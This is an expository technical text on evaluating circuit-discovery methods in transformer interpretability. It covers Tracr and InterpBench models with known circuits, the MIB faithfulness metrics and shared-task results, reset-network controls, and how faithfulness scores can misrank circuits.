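Researchers can check a result without manual labels in two ways. They can build a model around a circuit they have chosen, so that the labels are known from the design, or they can measure how well a candidate circuit reproduces the model's behavior, which requires no labels. The two approaches sometimes rank methods or circuits differently.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

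In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Users write the program in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations act on each position separately, like an MLP, and others gather values from several positions, like an attention head.

One compiled model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". An MLP implements the program's first step, marking every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. An attention head implements the second step, averaging the marks up to the current position. On the letters a, x, b, x, the model outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

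Nobody trains this model, so the compiler's output shows which components carry out the program. Conmy and colleagues count 10 edges in this circuit and 15 in the circuit of a second model, which reverses a list. These are the edge-level AUCs, with the distance between the model's output and the correct output as the metric:

| Task | Replacement | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
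| Proportion | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reversal | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |
| Proportion | Corrupted | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Reversal | Corrupted | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

When it replaced activations with zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits at every threshold above 0. Tracr models make this easier because most of their weights and activations are zero (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). An edge outside the circuit often carries zeros already, so replacing its value with zeros changes nothing, and ACDC removes the edge at any positive threshold. In a trained language model, almost every edge has some small effect, so the choice of threshold affects which edges ACDC keeps.

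Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning recovers both circuits perfectly too. With several methods at the maximum, the two models can no longer separate good methods from better ones. They are still a useful test of new software, since a method that fails on a 10-edge circuit probably has a bug or a mismatch between its ablation and the labels. (The mismatch explains ACDC's low scores with corrupted values, as Miller and colleagues found when they changed the labels.)

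### Training a model to use a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with known circuits whose weights look more like those of ordinary transformers. They started from interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Applied to a compiled model, it works like this:

1. Match each component of the compiled model's circuit to a component in the same layer of a new, larger transformer.
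2. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. Run the compiled model on the base, but patch one component with its value from the source. Do the same to the matching component of the new transformer.
3. Adjust the new transformer's weights to bring the two outputs closer together, and repeat.

Step 2 has a weakness because it never patches the components without a match. Suppose the compiled model computes 3*x* + 2 in a single component, while the new transformer adds up the outputs of three components. The matched one outputs 3*x* + 2, and the other two output *x* and −*x*. For *x* = 1 the total is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Patching the matched component with its value for *x* = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, the same as in the compiled model, so the training has nothing to correct. But patching the component that outputs *x* with its value for *x* = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. This component affects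 the output even though it is outside the chosen circuit, so the labels are wrong.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for this case. Their strict version of the training also patches unmatched components and penalises any departure from the correct output for the base input. The full training objective is

loss = error without patching + error when patching matched components + *w* × error when patching unmatched components,

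with the weight *w* between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained each main model until both kinds of patch gave the required output on every validation input.

InterpBench contains 86 such models. Of these, 85 have circuits taken from Tracr programs, and the last has a simplified IOI circuit with one duplicate token head, one S-inhibition head and one name mover head. In tests on the 16 main models, components outside the circuit had little effect after the strict training, but several had large effects after the original training.

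The labels still depend on the ablation method. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their means, only components in the circuit had an effect, but when they used zeros, components outside it did too. The penalty compares outputs across inputs, so a component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant without being penalized, and replacing its activation with zeros removes that constant.

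The training also constrains components, not individual edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that running only the listed edges of an InterpBench circuit could drop contributions that its components make. In one model, they needed 587 edges to reproduce a circuit with 30 listed edges. So an edge-level AUC on these models probably still depends on how someone coded the edges, even though the circuit's components are known.

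### Rankings on models with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues computed edge-level AUCs for ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and the node-masking and edge-masking versions of Subnetwork Probing. ACDC scored significantly higher than the node-masking version (*p* ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score from that version about 74% of the time. ACDC also differed significantly from EAP and the edge-masking version, but not from EAP-IG.

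This result is clearer than the comparison on three manual circuits, but the *p*-value may overstate the strength of the evidence. With one score per method on each of 16 models, a 74% advantage would give a *p*-value of about 0.02. The test probably used several scores per model, and scores from the same model are not independent. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because they found no significant difference between the two. It may be, but 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate gap.

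EAP did poorly, possibly because of how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found very small gradients in their models, perhaps because they had trained them to perfect agreement. This would hurt a method that relies on the gradient at the clean input, whereas EAP-IG also uses gradients at other inputs. If ordinary language models don't have such small gradients, EAP's low rank may be poor evidence of how well it performs on them.

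In a similar test for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one model to contain a known IOI circuit and computed AUCs over its edges. The highest AUC was 0.81, for a version of EAP-IG that gradually moves each component's activation, rather than the token embeddings, from corrupted to clean. Plain EAP scored 0.73, and a random ranking scored 0.44.

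Exact patching of every edge scored 0.28, well below random, although EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results are uneven across the benchmark because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it tests each edge separately. The smaller number of examples can hardly explain this score, since noise would pull the AUC towards the random value, not below it. Something made the circuit's edges rank systematically low, and results from a single model can't show whether this would happen elsewhere.

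### Do constructed models resemble ordinary ones?

The usual objection to all these tests is that a method could do well on constructed models and badly on real ones. Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how closely the two resemble each other. They trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks, ran ACDC on the InterpBench, Tracr and ordinary models at a range of thresholds, and recorded each model's accuracy after ablating the nodes that ACDC had rejected. In 11 randomly selected cases, the ordinary models' accuracies correlated more closely with those of the InterpBench models than with those of the Tracr models. In one example, the InterpBench model's weight distribution was also much closer to normal than the Tracr model's.

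That supports only the claim that, for small transformers that do one simple task, the strict training produces more realistic models than compiling does. A language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks. It also has backup heads and other partial substitutes, which the strict training is designed to eliminate by penalizing any component outside the circuit that could affect the output. InterpBench therefore leaves out much of what makes circuits in GPT-2 Small hard to label.

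Gupta and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on large ones. This is reasonable for many failures, but their own finding about gradients is a counterexample, since the training itself may have created the difficulty. A good score is at most necessary for trusting a method, and anyone who gets a bad score needs to explain it before discarding the method.

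### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The alternative is to study the real model and judge a circuit by what it does. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the IOI circuit. Let *F*(*M*) be the average metric for the full model, and *F*(*C*) the average when everything outside circuit *C* is ablated. For a set *K* of components, *M*∖*K* and *C*∖*K* are the model and the circuit with *K* ablated.

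- *C* is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- *C* is complete if |*F*(*M*∖*K*) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is small for every set *K* of components in *C*.
- *C* is minimal if, for every component *v* in *C*, there is some set *K* of other components in *C* for which |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*}))| is large.

Faithfulness alone is not enough because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. For example, a model might have two heads, A and B, that can each do the whole job, so its score *F* is 1 if either head works and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only A is faithful because it and the model both score 1. But it is incomplete because when A is ablated, the circuit scores 0, while the model still scores 1 because B can still do the job.

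A circuit with both heads passes the completeness test. It is also minimal because ablating B after A lowers the score from 1 to 0, even though ablating B alone changes nothing. The definition of minimality includes the set *K* so that backup components can qualify.

Testing completeness takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them or search for ones that fail the test. Most comparisons of automated methods measure faithfulness and the number of edges, but not completeness.

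### Two areas under the faithfulness curve

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio:

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the model does, and values above 1 mean that it prefers it more strongly.

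A single ratio depends on the size of the circuit, so they measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 100%, and compute two areas. With *k* for the share of edges kept:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under *f*(*k*). Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area under |1 − *f*(*k*)|. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Here is an invented example with only four sizes, in which straight lines join the points:

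| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, *f* | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Method 2, *f* | 0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.28 | 0.34 |

For method 1, the CPR is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90. Method 2's circuits do the task more strongly than the model, which gives it a better CPR but a worse CMD. CPR is suited to finding the components that help with a task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on that task, including the work of harmful components such as the Negative Name Movers.

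Like the area under the ROC curve, both areas are measured mostly over circuits too large to interpret, since circuits with more than 10% of the edges take up nine-tenths of the range. A method whose circuits were useless (*f* = 0) up to 1% of the edges (about 325 edges in GPT-2 Small) and perfect from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.014 at the circuit sizes MIB uses. That rounds to 0.01, one of the best scores anyone has reported on the benchmark. For someone who wants a circuit of 200 edges, *f* at that size is a better guide.

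### Results on MIB and the 2025 shared task

MIB covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The table gives CMD for three combinations of model and task, next to the AUC on the model with the known IOI circuit.

| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small, IOI | CMD, Qwen 2.5, IOI | CMD, Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
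|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP, means | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP-IG, moving embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the version of EAP-IG that moves the embeddings does best on average, on both CPR and CMD. Methods that select nodes do badly, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so each node uses up many of the edges a circuit is allowed. On the harder science questions in Llama 3.1, plain EAP did better than both versions of EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.18 against 0.22 and 0.37.

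On GPT-2 Small, EAP's CMD is 0.03 when it patches with corrupted values and 0.29 when it patches with means. This doesn't show that means are worse for discovering circuits, because the evaluation also uses corrupted values and so favors discovery with them. Matching methods raised AUCs against manual circuits in the same way.

The methods also rank differently by AUC than by CMD. EAP with means has a higher AUC than EAP with corrupted values, but a much worse CMD. Exact patching has the lowest AUC of all the methods, but the best (lowest) CMD on GPT-2 Small. The scores don't contradict each other, because the AUC was measured on the constructed model, but a good result there evidently didn't predict a good result on GPT-2 Small.

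In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on eight methods from three teams in the circuit track, scored on hidden test prompts:

- Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores.
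- Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how they chose edges from them. They recomputed the scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose sign kept changing, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation program.
- A team led by Brunello scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

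The combined method raised the CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the embedding version of EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. CMD, for which lower is better, improved only slightly, typically from 0.03 to 0.02 or from 0.05 to 0.04. Arad and colleagues' table shows some submissions doing worse than the strongest baselines, although they write that all submissions matched or beat them. The path method had a CMD of 0.57 on IOI in Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.01 for EAP-IG. Nikankin and colleagues' entry had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.09 for EAP.

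Exact patching on GPT-2 Small has a reported CPR of 2.30 and a reported CMD of 0.02, but these scores can't describe the same circuits. If *f* averages 2.30 over all circuit sizes, its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, is at least 1.30. The two scores must come from different selections of edges, probably by signed effect for CPR and by absolute effect for CMD, so they aren't evidence that one circuit is both strong and faithful.

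Arad and colleagues' table has no team scores for the model with the known circuit. The competition therefore shows progress in reproducing behaviour, but not whether the new methods are any better at recovering a known set of edges.

### Searching a network that lacks the behaviour

A flexible enough search might find a subgraph that produces the right output in almost any network. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with reset networks, which they made from the two-layer model in their induction experiments by shuffling the weights that compute each layer's queries, keys and values along one dimension. In models with MLPs, they also shuffled the MLP biases. Shuffling destroys the model's ability to do the task but preserves features such as the typical size of the activations in each layer.

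Each discovery method was then run on the reset network with the goal of matching the original trained network's output. The reset network has no circuit for the task, so a method that comes close to that output is constructing a circuit rather than discovering one.

All the methods came much closer to the target on the trained network than on the reset one, so they relied on something learned in training. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made progress on the reset network when they replaced activations with zeros, and Subnetwork Probing made some progress there with corrupted values too. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. ACDC, which only removes edges one at a time, did better on this test.

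The control takes little compute and requires no labels. However, it tests the method and doesn't show whether a particular circuit from the trained network is correct. The model was also small, with 305 edges. A method that learns a separate mask for each of 33,000 edges has far more freedom to construct a circuit rather than find an existing one, so the control would be worth repeating at that size.

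### High overlap with low faithfulness

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG and compared it with EAP and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. The tasks included IOI, Greater-Than, naming the country of a capital city, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For each method, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges and looked for one that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. If none did, they tried circuits of up to 2,000 edges. Before running each circuit, they removed any component that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

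EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on these tasks, but exact patching found more faithful circuits than either method on some of them. The circuits from both gradient methods still had high node overlap with circuits that researchers had found by patching, so high overlap did not guarantee faithfulness.

For example, suppose the real circuit is the chain E→A→B→O, and a method returns E→A, A→O, E→B and B→O. The method has found all four nodes, so its node overlap is perfect. But B never receives A's output, and if the task depends on that, the circuit fails completely.

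Scoring edges would catch this error in a circuit of three edges, but in the IOI reference circuit, which has 1,041, missing one edge lowers the true-positive rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, however important that edge is. Overlap scores weight every edge equally, while the circuit's behaviour can depend on a few of them. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

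They chose edges with a greedy search that builds up connected circuits, because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the top *n* edges, the method Syed and colleagues had used. The faithfulness of EAP therefore depends on both the edge scores and the selection method, whereas its AUC depends only on the scores.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether, of two circuits of equal size, the one that reproduces the model's answers less well can get the higher faithfulness score.

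The main faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, computed on 100 prompts. A second measure, computed on another 100 prompts, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, mistakes included. For Greater-Than, any valid year counted as correct. The second measure always used values from other prompts as replacements. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better KL score agrees with the model less often.

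Geng and colleagues' first experiment tested the KL score without a discovery method. They took manual circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and an acronym task, plus ten InterpBench circuits, and made variants of each by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. When the KL score used values from other prompts as replacements, it misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of variants on the four language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Using zeros instead raised the figure for Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than the 50% expected by chance.

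In the second experiment, they ran four methods 30 times each on every task and compared circuits from the same method. These are the results for the four language-model tasks, with the average loss of agreement in the misranked pairs in brackets:

| Method | Values from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
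| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Over all methods with values from other prompts, the rate was similar with KL divergence (18.0%), logit difference (16.4%) and probability difference (17.6%).

The size of the loss from a misranking matters as much as the misranking rate. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so the typical misranked pair in the first column differs by one or two prompts, and another sample could easily reverse which circuit counts as better. EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate in that column partly because most of its circuits are good. They averaged 98% agreement on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, so there is little real difference to rank. The results with zeros are harder to dismiss. Among the edited variants of the manual circuits, 10,607 of the 16,234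 misrankings with zeros lost at least five points, compared with 333 of 2,879 with values from other prompts.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a circuit can score well because it tolerates the altered inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point that persisted on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's values on some of the edges outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one choice of edges to restore gave the better circuit the better KL score on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough, typically those entering a single component.

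This makes their explanation plausible, but the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some reversals could have happened just because it made so many attempts. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses those too.

The study compares two measures of behaviour, so, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show directly that faithfulness misses the true mechanism. One of their tables gives some evidence, from an InterpBench task with a known circuit of 177 edges. The known circuit agreed with the model 97.78% of the time, while 30 different circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG averaged 100%. That average means all 30 scored higher than the known circuit, so none of them can be it. Choosing the circuit with the highest agreement would therefore have rejected the one the model was trained to use.

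Docstring is another reason for caution about manual circuits. The reference circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of prompts, and circuits from three of the four methods did slightly better on average. Nobody knows the true circuit for Docstring, so this could mean that the reference circuit is incomplete, or that several other circuits imitate the model equally poorly.

### Which check suits which question

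| Question | Suitable check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code for a new method work? | AUC on a Tracr model | Almost any working method can score perfectly |
| Can the method recover a particular set of components? | AUC on InterpBench models | One simple task per model, and possibly unusual gradients |
| Can this circuit stand in for the model on this task? | Faithfulness at the circuit's own size, on new prompts | Depends on the ablation, and other circuits may do as well |
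| Does the circuit include the backups? | Completeness | Too many subsets to test them all |
| Does the method find circuits where there are none? | Reset network | Tests the method and not the circuit |

For a task nobody has studied, only the last three checks can be run on the model itself. The reset-network check should come first, because a high faithfulness score means little if the same method can score as high on shuffled weights.

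A researcher can choose between two circuits of the same size by comparing their faithfulness under at least two kinds of ablation, using enough prompts that the gap between the circuits is larger than the variation between prompt samples. If the ranking changes with the kind of ablation, the scores are not a good reason to prefer either circuit. The researcher can then patch by hand the edges that appear in only one of them.
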